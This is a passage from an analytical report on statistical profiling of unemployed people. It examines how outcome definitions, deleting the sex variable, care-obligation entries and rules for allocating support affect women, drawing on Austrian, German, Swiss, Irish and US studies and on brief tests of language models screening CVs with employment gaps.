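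Analysts who want to predict employment must decide how to treat such exits, and the decision can affect many people. In *The Transition from Short- to Long-Term Unemployment*, O'Connell, McGuinness and Kelly (2012) built an Irish model from a questionnaire that 33,754 people answered when they claimed unemployment benefit in late 2006. At first they counted 41% as "stayers", who were still unemployed when the follow-up ended after 65 weeks, and 59% as "leavers".

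They then went through the reasons people had left. They moved 2,377 leavers to the stayers because these people had only switched to another benefit, and another 390 because they had been unemployed for at least 52 weeks in total. They moved 4,031 stayers to the leavers because they had been off the register for more than six weeks. They deleted 2,992 people who had left for unknown reasons. In all, they reclassified 20% of the sample and removed another 9%, but the share of stayers fell only from 41% to 39%.

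The invented mother would count as a leaver if she spent four months off the register, might count as a stayer if she switched to a carer's benefit, and would be dropped from the data if the reason was missing from her file. The prediction horizon seems to matter less. O'Connell and colleagues also fitted models for six and fifteen months and found that the same main characteristics predicted the outcome.

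### Hours, pay and people outside the data

None of the three outcomes measures how much a person works or earns. A woman who works 20 hours a week for 200 days in a fully insured job passes AMAS's 180-day test, while the same days in a marginal job would not count. If the agency converted her hours into full-time days, she would have 100 days and fail the test.

An outcome weighted by hours worked would probably widen the gender gap, since mothers work part-time much more often than fathers. An outcome based on earnings might widen it further. Either outcome could still suit an agency that gives more help to people with poor prospects and wants women to find jobs that pay enough to live on.

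The two outcomes based on the register count a part-time or marginal job only if it ends the registration. Where the rules let people work a few hours a week and stay registered, a woman who takes a marginal job and stays registered still counts as unemployed, while a woman in the same job who signs off counts as a success, whatever the job pays.

Under the German definition, training does not interrupt unemployment, so a woman who takes a nine-month course moves nine months closer to long-term unemployment. Szabo (2022), in *Algorithmic Profiling in the Austrian Labor Market*, imagines an agency where women asked for more help than men and some of the women stayed unemployed longer because of courses they did not need. A model fitted to that agency's records would rate women as harder to place because of those extra months.

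Benefit exhaustion, the usual American outcome, does not always reflect how long someone is out of work. Sullivan, Coffey and colleagues (2007), in *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models*, surveyed 53 state and territorial agencies and found that 50 predicted exhaustion. A mother who stops claiming benefits so that she can look after a child, and does not claim again, never exhausts them and so counts as a success. If a state grants fewer weeks of benefits to people with low past earnings, a woman who worked part-time can exhaust hers sooner than someone who worked full-time and is out of work for just as long.

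People who never register are missing whichever of these outcomes is used. The German file covers about 80% of the labour force, excluding the self-employed and civil servants, so it includes many women who left a job and stayed home without registering. Kern and colleagues had to remove them, along with everyone else with no spell of unemployment between 2010 and 2016, because without a spell there was no length for a model to predict.

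The German team, Kern and colleagues, varied the type of model, the features, the training years and the threshold. They state in their table of design decisions that they considered no alternative definition of the outcome. For mothers, that definition may well matter more than the choices the team tested.

### Deleting sex and refitting the model

The obvious response to a weight like the −0.14 for women in AMAS is to delete the sex field. How much this achieves depends on the other features. The arithmetic is easiest in a straight-line model, in which each feature adds directly to the predicted chance of finding work:

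chance = *a* + *b* × woman + *c* × break

Here "woman" and "break" are 1 if true and 0 if not. If the analyst deletes sex and fits the model again, the weight on the career break changes to

*c*′ = *c* + *b* × *d*

where *d* is the share of women among people with a break minus the share among people without one. Statisticians call this shift omitted-variable bias. Logistic regression behaves in much the same way, although the formula is then only approximate.

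Suppose *a* is 70%, *b* is −10 points and *c* is −20 points. Suppose also that women make up 80% of people with a break and 40% of the others. Then *d* is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the new weight on a break is −20 + (−10 × 0.4) = −24 points.

| | People | Chance with sex in the model | Chance after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men without a break | 420 | 70% | 66% |
| Women without a break | 280 | 60% | 66% |
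| Men with a break | 60 | 50% | 42% |
| Women with a break | 240 | 40% | 42% |

Deletion cuts the gap between men's and women's average scores by about half, from 16.7 points to 8.1. Women without a break gain 6 points, while women with a break gain only 2, although they are the ones whose careers show the child penalty. Men with a break lose 8 points because the model now scores them more like the women who make up most of their group.

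Real models have many more features, and the better these jointly predict a person's sex, the more of the weight on sex shifts to them when sex is removed. If occupation, industry, working hours, past wages and gaps in employment together predicted everyone's sex correctly, removing sex would change nobody's score.

An agency could also set the weight for women to zero without refitting the model. Every woman's score would then rise, but the model would overrate women compared with what the records show.

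Removing sex from a model can also lower women's scores, for instance when the same break from work predicts different outcomes for women and men. Suppose 60 women and 40 men have been out of work for two years, mostly for different reasons. If 36 of the women (60%) and 12 of the men (30%) then find work, a model without sex gives all of them a score of 48%, which is 12 points too low for the women and 18 too high for the men. An employer or agency that favours people above 50% would turn these women away because the men's lower rate pulled down their score.

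The harm depends on how the score is used. If help goes to people with low scores, and a model that omits sex underrates women with career breaks, more of these women receive help they don't need and some men miss out. If a break instead hurts women's prospects more than men's, because employers distrust mothers or schools close at noon, the model overrates these women, and more of them would miss out on help they need.

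Women sometimes do better than men. AMS said its model added to women's scores in long spells, so removing sex could take that bonus away. Szabo analysed survey and register data on 1,133 job seekers in Vienna aged 18 to 28. Nearly 40% of the women and about 30% of the men worked more than 90 days in the following seven months. Subtracting 0.14 from these women's sums would be wrong for them as a group. The widest difference was between mothers of young children and women without young children, which a single weight for sex cannot represent.

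Szabo also tried adding features, testing fourteen sets in several kinds of model. Some were drawn from AMAS and others from survey answers about attitudes, behaviour and personality. A broad mix of administrative and survey data improved both accuracy and fairness with every kind of model, although Szabo still found a general trade-off between the two. The test group had only 160 people, so a few of them could change the ranking of the feature sets. Still, the finding fits the reasoning above, because a model with data on why someone was out of work relies less on a break as a rough substitute for the reason.

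### What deletion changed in the German data

The German studies are much larger, using a 2% random sample of the Federal Employment Agency's records, with 643,690 spells of unemployment among 303,724 people from 2010 to 2016. About 15% of the spells lasted more than a year. The 157 features describe age, education, place of residence, the last job and earlier periods of work, unemployment and benefit receipt, but include no information about children. Several features are likely proxies for gender, such as industry, the last wage, time in full-time and marginal jobs, and whether the last job was part-time.

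Kern and colleagues used four methods: ordinary logistic regression, a penalised version that shrinks unhelpful weights, random forests, and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. They fitted each model to earlier years, with and without sex and nationality, and tested it on all the spells that began in 2015 or 2016. They then applied three rules, which selected the 10% of spells with the highest risk, the top 25%, or the middle 50%.

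The AUC measures overall performance. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unemployment spell that became long-term has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The gaps between women and men come from an earlier version of the work, *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: A German Case Study* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021), whose models used neither sex nor nationality. A positive gap means that the rule selected a larger share of women's spells than of men's. All figures are for 2016, with models fitted to data from 2010 to 2015.

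| Model | AUC without sex and nationality | AUC with them | Gap, top 10% | Gap, top 25% | Gap, middle 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.700 | 0.703 | +2 points | +3 points | 0 points |
| Penalised regression | 0.760 | 0.760 | +3 points | +6 points | −2 points |
| Random forest | 0.764 | 0.764 | +3 points | +6 points | −3 points |
| Gradient boosting | 0.770 | 0.771 | +3 points | +7 points | −3 points |

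Leaving out sex and nationality hardly affected performance or whether people with similar features were classified alike. Kern and colleagues compared each spell's classification with those of its five nearest neighbours, and the resulting consistency score changed by at most 0.01.

The AUC may be unchanged because sex adds little once a model has a detailed work history, or because the other features already carry most of the information about sex. An unchanged AUC is consistent with both explanations. It also doesn't prove that women's scores stayed the same, because some could rise while others fell. The gender gap charts in the 2024 article pool the models with and without sex and nationality, so they don't isolate the effect of removing these characteristics. Bach and colleagues do report that the broad differences between models in who was selected looked similar when the models could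 use them.

A gap clearly remained without the sex field. In 2016, women's spells were only about 1 percentage point more likely than men's to become long-term, but under the 25% rule, the share gradient boosting selected was 7 points higher for women's spells than for men's. Because the rule selects a quarter of all spells, this means it selected roughly 29% of women's and 22% of men's.

Part of the increase is because the rule selects about twice as many spells as actually become long-term. But even relative to the number selected, the difference between women and men is several times larger than in the outcomes. Kern and colleagues find that the 10% rule reflects the true group differences most closely. For women, this is true when the gap is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured relative to the share of spells selected, because a gap of 3 points when 10% are selected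 is proportionally about as large as a gap of 7 points when 25% are selected.

Education accounts for much of the pattern. Among people with a high-school diploma, the 2021 preprint found that the rules selected women at the same rate as men or at a rate up to 4 points lower. The extra women on the high-risk lists therefore mostly had no diploma.

The team also tested whether older records made the models more discriminatory. When they refitted the models with data from 2015 alone, the gender gaps changed by no more than 1 point.

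The gaps between women and men were small compared with those between Germans and non-Germans. Under the 25% rule, the random forest selected a 13 percentage point smaller share of spells for non-Germans than for Germans. Kern and colleagues also found that the predictions were about equally accurate for women and men but less accurate for non-Germans. With the 25% rule, even the best model missed 42% of the 2016 spells that became long-term.

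### Similar accuracy, different people

Two models can have similar results for women as a group and still select different women. For each pair of models, Bach and colleagues divided the number of spells that both classified as high-risk by the number that at least one did. This overlap was about 54% for ordinary and penalised logistic regression under both the 10% and the 25% rule.

If two equally long lists have an overlap of 54%, about 30% of the spells on each are missing from the other. Under the 25% rule in 2016, that is about 6,700 of 22,400 spells. Because the data are a 2% sample, the same change of method across the whole country would replace more than 300,000 spells.

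Ordinary regression was also the weakest of the four models, so some of this disagreement reflects its errors. The random forest and gradient boosting had almost the same AUC, yet about a fifth of the spells on their top-10% lists differed, and about a tenth differed under the 25% rule. Age mattered most in both of these tree-based models, while the two regressions depended more on past employment, unemployment and benefits.

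Under the 10% rule, Bach and colleagues found that the balance of women and men differed little between models. An audit that compares only the totals could therefore approve a change of model that takes help from some women and gives it to others. Under the 25% rule, the totals did differ, with a gap of 3 points for ordinary regression and 6 or 7 for the other models. Ordinary regression was also the least accurate model, so its smaller gap is a poor reason to choose it.

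### Models that people can read

*Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (Räz, 2025) compared black-box models with models whose workings are easier to follow, using Swiss records from 2014 to 2019. The data had between 164,000 and 181,000 observations a year and 57 features, including sex, marital status, insured income, and previous and desired working hours as a share of full-time. People counted as long-term unemployed if they received unemployment benefit in each of the first twelve months, so a mother who went without benefit for one of those months would not count.

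The two readable models were logistic regression and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and a limited number of terms for pairs of features. An analyst can plot every curve. The curve for insured income, for example, showed the risk rising up to about 4,000 francs, falling until about 6,000 and then rising again. A paired term can let a feature such as marital status affect the predicted risk differently for women and men.

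In the 2019 test data, the best black-box model was XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, with an AUC of 0.762. Logistic regression and a boosting machine, both readable models, reached 0.759, and a random forest reached 0.744. In the earlier validation years, logistic regression was further behind XGBoost, but the readable boosting machine stayed within 0.01 of it. This evidence suggests that an agency loses very little accuracy by choosing a model whose treatment of part-time work anyone can inspect.

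Räz also found that a boosting machine with only five main features reached an AUC of just under 0.74. Dropping a suspected proxy may therefore lower the AUC only slightly. This is uncertain because Räz removed the least important features, and a proxy could be among the most important.

The Swiss study does not show whether readable models are fairer to women, because Räz tested fairness between three age groups and published no error rates for women and men. The curves can also be misleading. By the formula, if the model leaves out sex, the curve for desired hours includes part of the effect of being a woman, and the plot does not show how much.

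### Separate models for women and men

Some agencies have fitted separate models for women and men instead of deleting sex, so each feature has one weight for women and another for men. In the invented example of the two-year break, the women would correctly get 60% and the men 30%. AMAS did this for a single feature, care obligations, which it counted only for women.

Denmark went much further in dividing job seekers into groups. O'Connell and colleagues describe a national system, introduced in 2004, that estimated a person's chance of still being unemployed six months later. Its designers used 120 subgroups, defined by sex, age, region and entitlement to benefit. Smaller groups supply fewer records, so the weights become less reliable. Separate models also reproduce past discrimination against women, and may do so more precisely than a shared model.

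The Irish results show why a single weight for women may be too crude. O'Connell and colleagues found that men's predicted risks formed roughly a bell curve, while women's had two peaks, which the researchers took to mean that a larger proportion of women were at risk of long-term unemployment. Adding the same amount to every woman's sum would move both peaks without explaining why there are two. The number of children and a spouse's earnings, which both affected the risk in the Irish model, may be part of the reason. The position of the threshold also matters more with two peaks, because moving it through a peak would reclassify many women, while moving it between the peaks would reclassify few.

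Separate models require data on each person's sex, so they cannot be used where the law forbids using that information. A 1993 U.S. law requires states to profile new benefit claimants, according to the Washington State Employment Security Department's *Worker profiling and reemployment services*. O'Connell and colleagues report that, because of civil rights concerns, the state models may not include sex, age or race. U.S. Department of Labor regulations in force since December 2016 also prohibit sex discrimination in federally funded workforce programmes. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Labor (2023) notes that this prohibition covers criteria and administrative methods that lead to discrimination. Australia, by contrast, openly included sex among the 18 factors in its national score.

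Much of the information the American models use differs between women and men. In the survey by Sullivan and colleagues, 40 of the 53 agencies used job tenure, 39 used industry, 39 used education and 30 used occupation. A woman who changed employers after having a child has a short tenure, and the model can legally deduct points for that.

O'Connell and colleagues think that the ban tends to weaken the models' predictions, whereas Kern and colleagues lost almost no accuracy by leaving sex out. Both can be right, because the effect may depend on the number of features. With 157 features, removing sex may make little difference because the other features contain so much of the same information. With five or six, removing it is likely to reduce accuracy more, but the model also has fewer ways to infer sex from the remaining features.

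## Care obligations in records and models

Job tenure and part-time work reflect care only indirectly, but some agencies ask about care itself. Austrian law allows AMS to record a job seeker's care obligations, as Allhutter and colleagues note, and AMAS used the entry. How such a model treats carers depends first on whose files contain that entry.

### How an agency learns about care

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
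|---|---|---|
| Job seeker's own statement | A duty the person chose to report | Hours of care, and people who keep quiet for fear of harming their chances |
| Number and ages of children | How much care the household probably needs | Who provides it, and any care for adult relatives |
| Parental leave in insurance data | The dates of a formal leave | Care outside the leave, including by fathers who took none |
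| Lone-parent status | A household without a second parent | Shared custody, and couples in which one parent does nearly everything |
| Gap in a CV | Time without a job | The reason for it |

None of these sources records whether a parent has childcare, which may decide whether she can start work at short notice. A woman whose mother can look after her child can have the same file as a woman waiting for a nursery place.

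Administrative rules also affect who appears as a carer. When parents live together, Austrian family allowance law gives the first claim to the one who mainly runs the household, and presumes that this is the mother until someone proves otherwise. An agency that inferred care from these payments would identify mostly mothers as carers, whoever looked after the children. If the agency relied on a child's main address instead, a separated father who has his daughter every second week might count as childless.

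There is no sign that AMAS used family allowance data. Job seekers seem to report care obligations themselves, through the online registration form or in later conversations with an adviser. AMS described to the Ombud for Equal Treatment how it checks such statements, but mentioned no check on care. If advisers ask women about childcare more often than they ask men, the records will undercount male carers.

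Holl and colleagues list care obligations as a yes-or-no feature and call it a "Synthesis concept", after the company that built the model. They don't define it, so an outsider cannot tell whether looking after a father with dementia counts, or up to what age a child does. A "yes" could cover both a newborn and a 14-year-old. The model used the latest available entry, so a woman whose son has since started school might keep the deduction until someone updates her file.

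### Counting care only for women

The printed equation deducts 0.15 from anyone with care obligations. Holl and colleagues add "nur für Frauen" ("only for women") only in the list of fields for the final table. AMS told the Ombud that regressions run during development had found an effect on unemployed women's return to work but none on men's. It did not give the estimated weight for men, its margin of error or the number of men with care obligations in the data.

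A regression can test whether care matters differently for women and men by including an interaction, a term that applies only when two features occur together:

sum = *a* + *b* × woman + *c* × care + *d* × (woman × care)

Care obligations change the sum by *c* for a man and by *c* + *d* for a woman, so *d* is the extra effect for women. AMS in effect reported that *c* was about zero and *c* + *d* was not. It then dropped *c*, which left a single weight for women with care obligations.

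AMS may have found no effect of care obligations on men's chances because there was none, because it had too few male carers on file to detect one, or because most men recorded as having care obligations did little of the caring.

Whether an analyst detects an effect of care obligations depends partly on how many carers are in the data. Suppose that 60% of men without care obligations find work, compared with 56% of male carers. If the data include only 400 male carers, their observed rate could easily differ from 56% by five points in either direction, so an analyst might find no clear effect. With 20,000 female carers, the margin would be about 0.7 points, and the same four-point drop would be clear. AMS developed its model on the careers of 1.2 million clients and may have had far more than 400 male carers. Without the number, nobody outside the project can judge whether "no effect" means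 that care obligations made no difference for men or that the data included too few male carers to show one.

Even a large sample would not help if the entry means different things for women and men. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 fathers with recorded care obligations, 800 have a partner who does most of the caring, and 62% of these men find work. The other 200 are the main carers, and 45% of them find work. The overall rate for the 1,000 fathers is 58.6%, only 1.4 points below the 60% for men without an entry. An analyst who drops the variable because the gap is so small gives the 200 main carers a score of about 60%, 15 points too high.

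In the 2024 European survey, one man in five spent more than 35 hours a week on childcare. A regression on a yes-or-no entry about care obligations cannot separate these men from fathers who ticked the same box but went out to work every day.

The apparent size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. A deduction of 0.15 lowers a score of 50% to 46.3%, but a score of 90% only to 88.6%. If men start with better chances, an analyst who compares percentage-point changes in success rates might therefore see a weaker effect among men even though the weights are equal.

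There was little predictive reason to leave out the men's weight. If the weight really was zero, keeping it would not have changed anyone's score. Leaving it out did make the table smaller, which is a fair reason if the scores came from the table. If they came from the equation, the reason is weak, because keeping the weight would have added only one number.

If care obligations reduce the chances of a father who is the main carer as much as the equation assumes they reduce a woman's, the model overestimates his chances by three or four percentage points near the middle of the scale. This changes his group only if his score is between 66% and about 69%, in which case he goes into group A and a woman with the same real chances goes into group B. An adviser who knows about his children can still change his group.

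The single weight also hides other differences among women. Szabo's results for mothers of young children suggest that recording the child's age would have worked better than a plain "yes". Lopez (2021), in *Bias does not equal bias*, also objects to how the deductions accumulate. A woman over 50 with care obligations and a non-EU passport might fall into group C because her deductions add up, when any one of these features alone would have left her in group B.

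### How other systems record family circumstances

The questionnaire for the Irish model covered the number of children and a spouse's earnings, not just a yes or no on care obligations. O'Connell and colleagues also analysed women's and men's risks separately. This way, a father's children can count in the model if they affect his chances, and analysts don't have to rule that out beforehand.

A count of children still mixes two influences, because more children mean more care but also, as in the Minnesota study, more pressure to earn. A spouse's earnings may help separate the two, since a parent with a well-paid partner can afford to wait for a job with suitable hours. Neither number shows which parent stays home when a child is ill.

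Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument, a questionnaire that gave points for disadvantage, included a factor for whether someone lived alone, with a partner or as a lone parent. According to AMS's letter to the Ombud, the Australian state paid private companies to place job seekers and set the fees by each person's prospects. A lone parent whose circumstances added points could therefore earn a provider a higher fee. Lone parenthood is easier to establish than "care obligations", but the category leaves out a married woman who does all the caring and anyone who looks after an elderly parent.

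Other datasets contain even less about care obligations. The German records include nothing about children, and the Swiss records include only marital status. Marital status is a poor proxy for care obligations, since many married people have no children at home and many parents are unmarried.

| System or data | Family information | Can it count differently for women and men? |
|---|---|---|
| Austria (AMAS) | Care obligations, yes or no | Yes, because only women's count |
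| Ireland | Number of children, spouse's earnings | Yes, where analysts fit separate models |
| Switzerland (research data) | Marital status | Yes, with a paired term |
| Germany (research data) | No information on children | Only through traces such as part-time work |

### One weight, several causes

A weight for care measures the difference in outcomes between women who have the entry and women who don't, after the model has accounted for the other features. It therefore includes the effects of everything else that differs between the two groups. Some carers can work only 20 hours a week or only in the mornings, some live where the nursery closes at noon, and some apply to employers who avoid mothers. The entry may also be more common among women whose childcare has just fallen through, because they are the ones who mention childcare to an adviser.

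In two hypothetical towns, 60% of women without care obligations find work, compared with 50% of women with them. A logistic regression gives care obligations a weight of −0.41 in both towns. The gap arises in the first town because nurseries close at noon, and in the second, where they stay open until six, because employers throw away mothers' applications. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find the model equally accurate in both. Yet longer nursery hours would help only in the first town, action against employers would help only in the second, and a training course might not help in either.

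The weight also stays in the model after its cause is gone. If the first town extends its nursery hours, the model keeps deducting 0.41 until someone refits it to newer records, which take time to accumulate. The estimates that Holl and colleagues documented in 2018 used spells of unemployment from 2015 and 2016, because the analysts needed to know what had happened afterwards. Lopez points out that a logistic regression of this kind has no term for time and assumes that the labour market will continue as before. Lopez's example is the pandemic, which upset Austrian tourism and retail within weeks, but a new nursery would also break that assumption on a small scale.

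Registration adds another distortion, because the model's data include only carers who were still able to look for a job. The weight for care obligations could therefore be about right for women registered with the agency but understate how much care keeps women in general out of work.

Austrian officials defended the deductions as accurate. Kocher told parliament that a probability cannot discriminate and can only point to discrimination that already exists in the labour market. The head of AMS said the system captured a "harsh reality". Allhutter and colleagues answer that the weights come from the records of hundreds of thousands of people and reflect companies' hiring practices and the wider economy more than anything an individual job seeker has done. But the features in a woman's file are easier to see than the weights, so her own characteristics can appear to cause her low score.

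Kocher's argument is only partly convincing. A weight of −0.15 is a measurement and doesn't itself discriminate, but it isn't proof of discrimination either, since nursery opening hours could produce the same number. An agency also does more than measure when it uses the score to decide who gets help.

The care variable may combine historical bias with measurement bias, roughly what Lopez calls "societal" and "socio-technical" bias. The deduction for mothers could accurately summarize what happened to them, while the zero for fathers may only reflect how rarely the agency recorded men as main carers when they were.

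### How employers treat mothers and career breaks

Experiments can isolate the employer's part because researchers can send out applications that differ only in parenthood. In *Getting a Job*, Correll, Benard and Paik (2007) first had 192 American undergraduates judge equally qualified applicants for a marketing job. A line about work for a parent-teacher association identified some applicants as parents. The students recommended hiring 84% of the childless women but only 47% of the mothers, and proposed a starting salary about $11,000 lower for mothers. They offered fathers slightly more than childless men.

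The same team then sent pairs of applications to 638 employers. Childless women got callbacks from 6.6% of employers and mothers from 3.1%, while fathers did no worse than childless men. The often-quoted ratio of about two to one rests on only some 30 callbacks to women, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

By contrast, a larger Swedish experiment, *Do Employers Prefer Fathers?* (Bygren, Erlandsson and Gähler, 2017), sent applications for 2,144 jobs with randomly assigned sex and parenthood and found no systematic difference in callbacks by either. This is consistent with Sweden having one of the smaller child penalties, though a callback experiment cannot show why mothers' employment falls less there.

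The study closest to the Austrian case is *Discrimination in hiring based on potential and realized fertility* (Becker, Fernandes and Weichselbaumer, 2019), which is based on about 9,000 applications sent from fictitious women to employers in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. For part-time jobs, married women with older children did better than other women, and married women without children did worse than single women without children. Employers were likely trying to avoid a future pregnancy. The study found no such differences for full-time jobs.

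These results fit badly with a single deduction for care. The women who were called back least often had no children, so a care entry would not identify them, and the mothers of older children, who were called back most often, might well lose 0.15. However, a callback is only one step towards 90 days of work. For example, the mother of a ten-year-old may get the interview but turn down the job because the shift starts at six.

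Career breaks seem to put employers off fathers as well as mothers. In *From Opt Out to Blocked Out*, Weisshaar (2018) sent more than 3,000 applications from fictitious parents to professional jobs in American cities. Some of the parents were employed, some had been unemployed for a while, and some had spent the same length of time at home with their children.

| Callback rate | Mothers | Fathers |
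|---|---|---|
| In work | 15.3% | 14.6% |
| Unemployed | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| At home with children | 4.9% | 5.4% |

Staying at home reduced callbacks by roughly two thirds for both sexes, much more than an equally long spell of unemployment did. If Austrian employers react in the same way, time spent on care would hurt the few fathers whose CVs show it. Such an effect is hard to reconcile with a weight of exactly zero for men's care obligations, although a regression on data mostly from fathers who never took a break could easily miss it.

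A model feature that counts days out of work treats unemployed parents and parents at home alike, but these employers called unemployed parents nearly twice as often. A model that has only the length of a gap therefore lacks information that the reason for it would provide.

In *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*, Kristal, Nicks and colleagues (2023) sent 9,022 applications to British employers. Some CVs gave the dates of each job, and others gave only the number of years in it. Leaving out the dates raised callbacks by about 8% compared with dated CVs without a gap, and by about 15% compared with dated CVs with one. Employers may have paid more attention to experience when it appeared as a total, and a gap is also harder to spot without dates.

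### Language models and gaps in a CV

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now read a CV and assess it in writing. They have no published weight for a career break, so researchers test them much as they test employers, by changing one detail in a CV and comparing the answers.

*Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of how GPT-3.5, Bard and Claude match CVs to job categories. It is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced all three. The researchers varied race and sex, and added details such as parental leave, pregnancy or political affiliation. The results changed little with race or sex, but the models differed in how they handled pregnancy and politics. A model's output may therefore change when a CV mentions a woman's family, even if it does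 not change with her first name.

Newer models express favourable views of people with employment gaps. *BiasLab* (2026) gave ten models the statement that a candidate with a gap performs as well on the job as one without. It also gave them the opposite statement, in case a model tended to agree with whatever it read. All ten leaned towards equal performance, with average scores from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.78 for GPT-5.2, where zero means no leaning either way. For most models, the leaning was similar under both wordings.

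A model, like a recruiter, can endorse a general statement about gaps and still put the CV with the gap second when ranking two applicants, so these scores do not show how a model would screen applicants. The statement also doesn't mention parental leave, so the scores do not show whether a model treats a mother's year at home like any other year-long gap. The favourable view itself is unproven. *BiasLab* states that no known published study has established whether people with gaps perform as well once hired.

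A recruitment system can also be designed to ignore employment gaps. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) describes a matching tool that extracts job titles from a CV, but not the names of employers or educational institutions, and does not assess how long or how continuously someone has worked. The researchers conclude that the matching itself does not penalize an irregular career. Such a career may even help, because varied jobs offer more skills and experiences that could match a vacancy.

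That conclusion holds for the gap itself, but a parent who spent six years at home may have held fewer jobs, and so have fewer job titles for the tool to match. The recruiter and the client company also make their own judgements after the software has finished, and the researchers name both as points where bias can still enter. A recruiter who opens the original CV can see the gap from the dates.

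## From score to support

A recruiter who ranks applicants by score calls the people at the top, so a low score can only hurt an applicant. At an employment service, a low score can move a woman up the queue for a training place or remove her from it, depending on the agency's rule for using the score. Two agencies could use the same model with opposite rules.

### Opposite rules for the same score

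The Flemish employment service uses its scores to contact the people at highest risk of long-term unemployment first. Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, contrast this with the Austrian plan to concentrate support on people with middling prospects. The Austrian choice was unusual. Most countries that profile job seekers use the score as an early warning, according to Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022) at WIFO, the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*. The Vienna Chamber of Labour and the Austrian Trade Union Federation commissioned their study.

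AMS planned to give the middle group (group B) access to every programme and far more contact with advisers. People in the high group would mostly look for work on their own, without wage subsidies or most courses, because AMS expected them to find jobs quickly. People in the low group would mainly get BBEN, a cheaper form of outside counselling, because AMS thought that expensive programmes did too little for them. In 2020, Austria spent about €3,000 per person on training, €4,450 on a wage subsidy, and between €7,829 and €9,200 on a temporary job in a social enterprise or non-profit project.

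The same mistake by the model therefore has different consequences in the two places:

| Her rating | Flemish rule | Austrian plan |
|---|---|---|
| Too high: the model rates her as likely to find work, but she stays out of work (a missed case) | She waits longer for a call | In the high group, she loses most courses and subsidies |
| Too low: she would have found work | She gets an early call she did not need | In the low group, she loses the expensive programmes |
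| Correctly low | She gets an early call | She loses the expensive programmes |

In Flanders, only a missed case harms the job seeker. Under the Austrian plan, overrating and underrating can both harm her, and so can a correct low rating. Overrating can also help, since a woman with very poor prospects who is mistakenly put in the middle group keeps her chance of a course. Counting only missed cases in an audit of the Austrian plan would leave out everyone who lost a course because of a low rating.

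A low score would not have excluded every returning mother from support. AMS meant to keep its existing target groups, whose members could get programmes whatever their score, and it pays wage subsidies for people returning to work after a break, among others. It also has a spending target for women. From 2016 to 2019, at least half of its programme money without a fixed purpose had to go to women, and since then their share has had to be 3.5 percentage points above their share of the unemployed.

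### A labour market small enough to calculate

Zezulka and Genin used a toy model to show how the two rules affect the gap between women and everyone else. Women make up half of the job seekers in the model. Care obligations apply to 60% of women and 20% of the others, and 20% of each group are well educated. Everyone starts with a 50% risk of long-term unemployment. Care obligations raise that risk by 30 percentage points, while a good education and a place in a labour market programme each lower it by 20. Gender has no direct effect on the risk.

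Before profiling, the service hands out places at random to 40% of people. The share who become long-term unemployed is then

women: 50 + 0.6 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 56%

others: 50 + 0.2 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 44%

The service then fits a logistic regression to gender, care and education, and assigns places by predicted risk. The Flemish-style rule gives places to the 40% at highest risk, who are exactly the people with care obligations. The Austrian-style rule considers only people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk. Because more people qualify than there are places, each has a two-thirds chance of getting one.

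| | Random places | Flemish-style | Austrian-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a place | 40% | 60% | 29% |
| Others with a place | 40% | 20% | 56% |
| Women long-term unemployed | 56% | 52% | 58% |
| Others long-term unemployed | 44% | 48% | 41% |
| Gap | 12 points | 4 points | 17 points |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 49% |

The Austrian-style rule widens the gap because it gives no places to the 48% of women who have both care obligations and little education. Their risk without help is 80%, the highest in the model. Only 16% of the others have the same two disadvantages, and they keep their two-thirds chance.

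The size of the gap follows from who gets the places. Without any programme it would be 12 points, because care adds 30 points to the risk and is 40 percentage points more common among women. Each place lowers a person's risk by 20 points, so

gap = 12 + 20 × (share of others with a place − share of women with a place)

This gives 12 + 20 × (0.20 − 0.60) = 4 for the Flemish-style rule and 12 + 20 × (0.56 − 0.29), or about 17, for the Austrian-style one.

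Two of the results are weaker than they look. Women and others with the same care obligations and education have the same risk in this model, so the rule can treat them differently only if the fitted regression gave gender a small weight and the cutoff fell between the two scores. With unlimited data from this population, that weight would be zero, which suggests that chance produced it. The widening of the gap depends on whether the rule excludes the people at highest risk, those with care obligations and little education. If it excluded all of them and still filled 40% of the places, the gap would be about 15 points, compared with about 11 if it let them all in.

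The total falls from 50% to 49% entirely because the Austrian-style rule gives out slightly more places than the service had planned. About 64% of people qualify under the rule and two thirds of them get a place, which is 43% of everyone instead of the planned 40%. The fall is not a gain in efficiency, since a place helps everyone equally in this model and moving places from one person to another cannot change the total.

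Both rules use the same predictions, so any test of the predictions alone would give them identical results. Zezulka and Genin propose that an agency forecast the effect of a rule before introducing it. For each combination of features and support, the agency multiplies three numbers:

(past rate of long-term unemployment with those features and that support) × (share of the group with those features) × (share of them who would get that support under the new rule)

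The forecast for the group is the sum over all combinations. For instance, women with care obligations and little education contribute 0.80 × 0.48 × 1, or 38 of the 58 points for women under the Austrian-style rule. The agency can take the first two factors from its records and the third from the rule.

The forecast requires strong assumptions. The records must contain everything that influenced both who got support and who found work. The programmes must work as well as before for people with the same features, and the mix of people who register must stay the same. The new rule also must not send people to programmes that no one with their features had taken before, such as sending women to a programme that had only ever taken men. In Austria, the requirement for complete records would be hard to meet for mothers, since AMAS recorded care only as a yes or no.

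### What AMS's programmes changed

The toy model assumes that a programme place helps everyone equally, while AMS assumed that it would help people in the low group too little to justify the cost. Eppel and colleagues tested AMS's assumption on the records of people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, before AMS had the groups. They worked out which group each person would have been in. In those years, people with low prospects still took part in the programmes that the plan would largely have closed to them.

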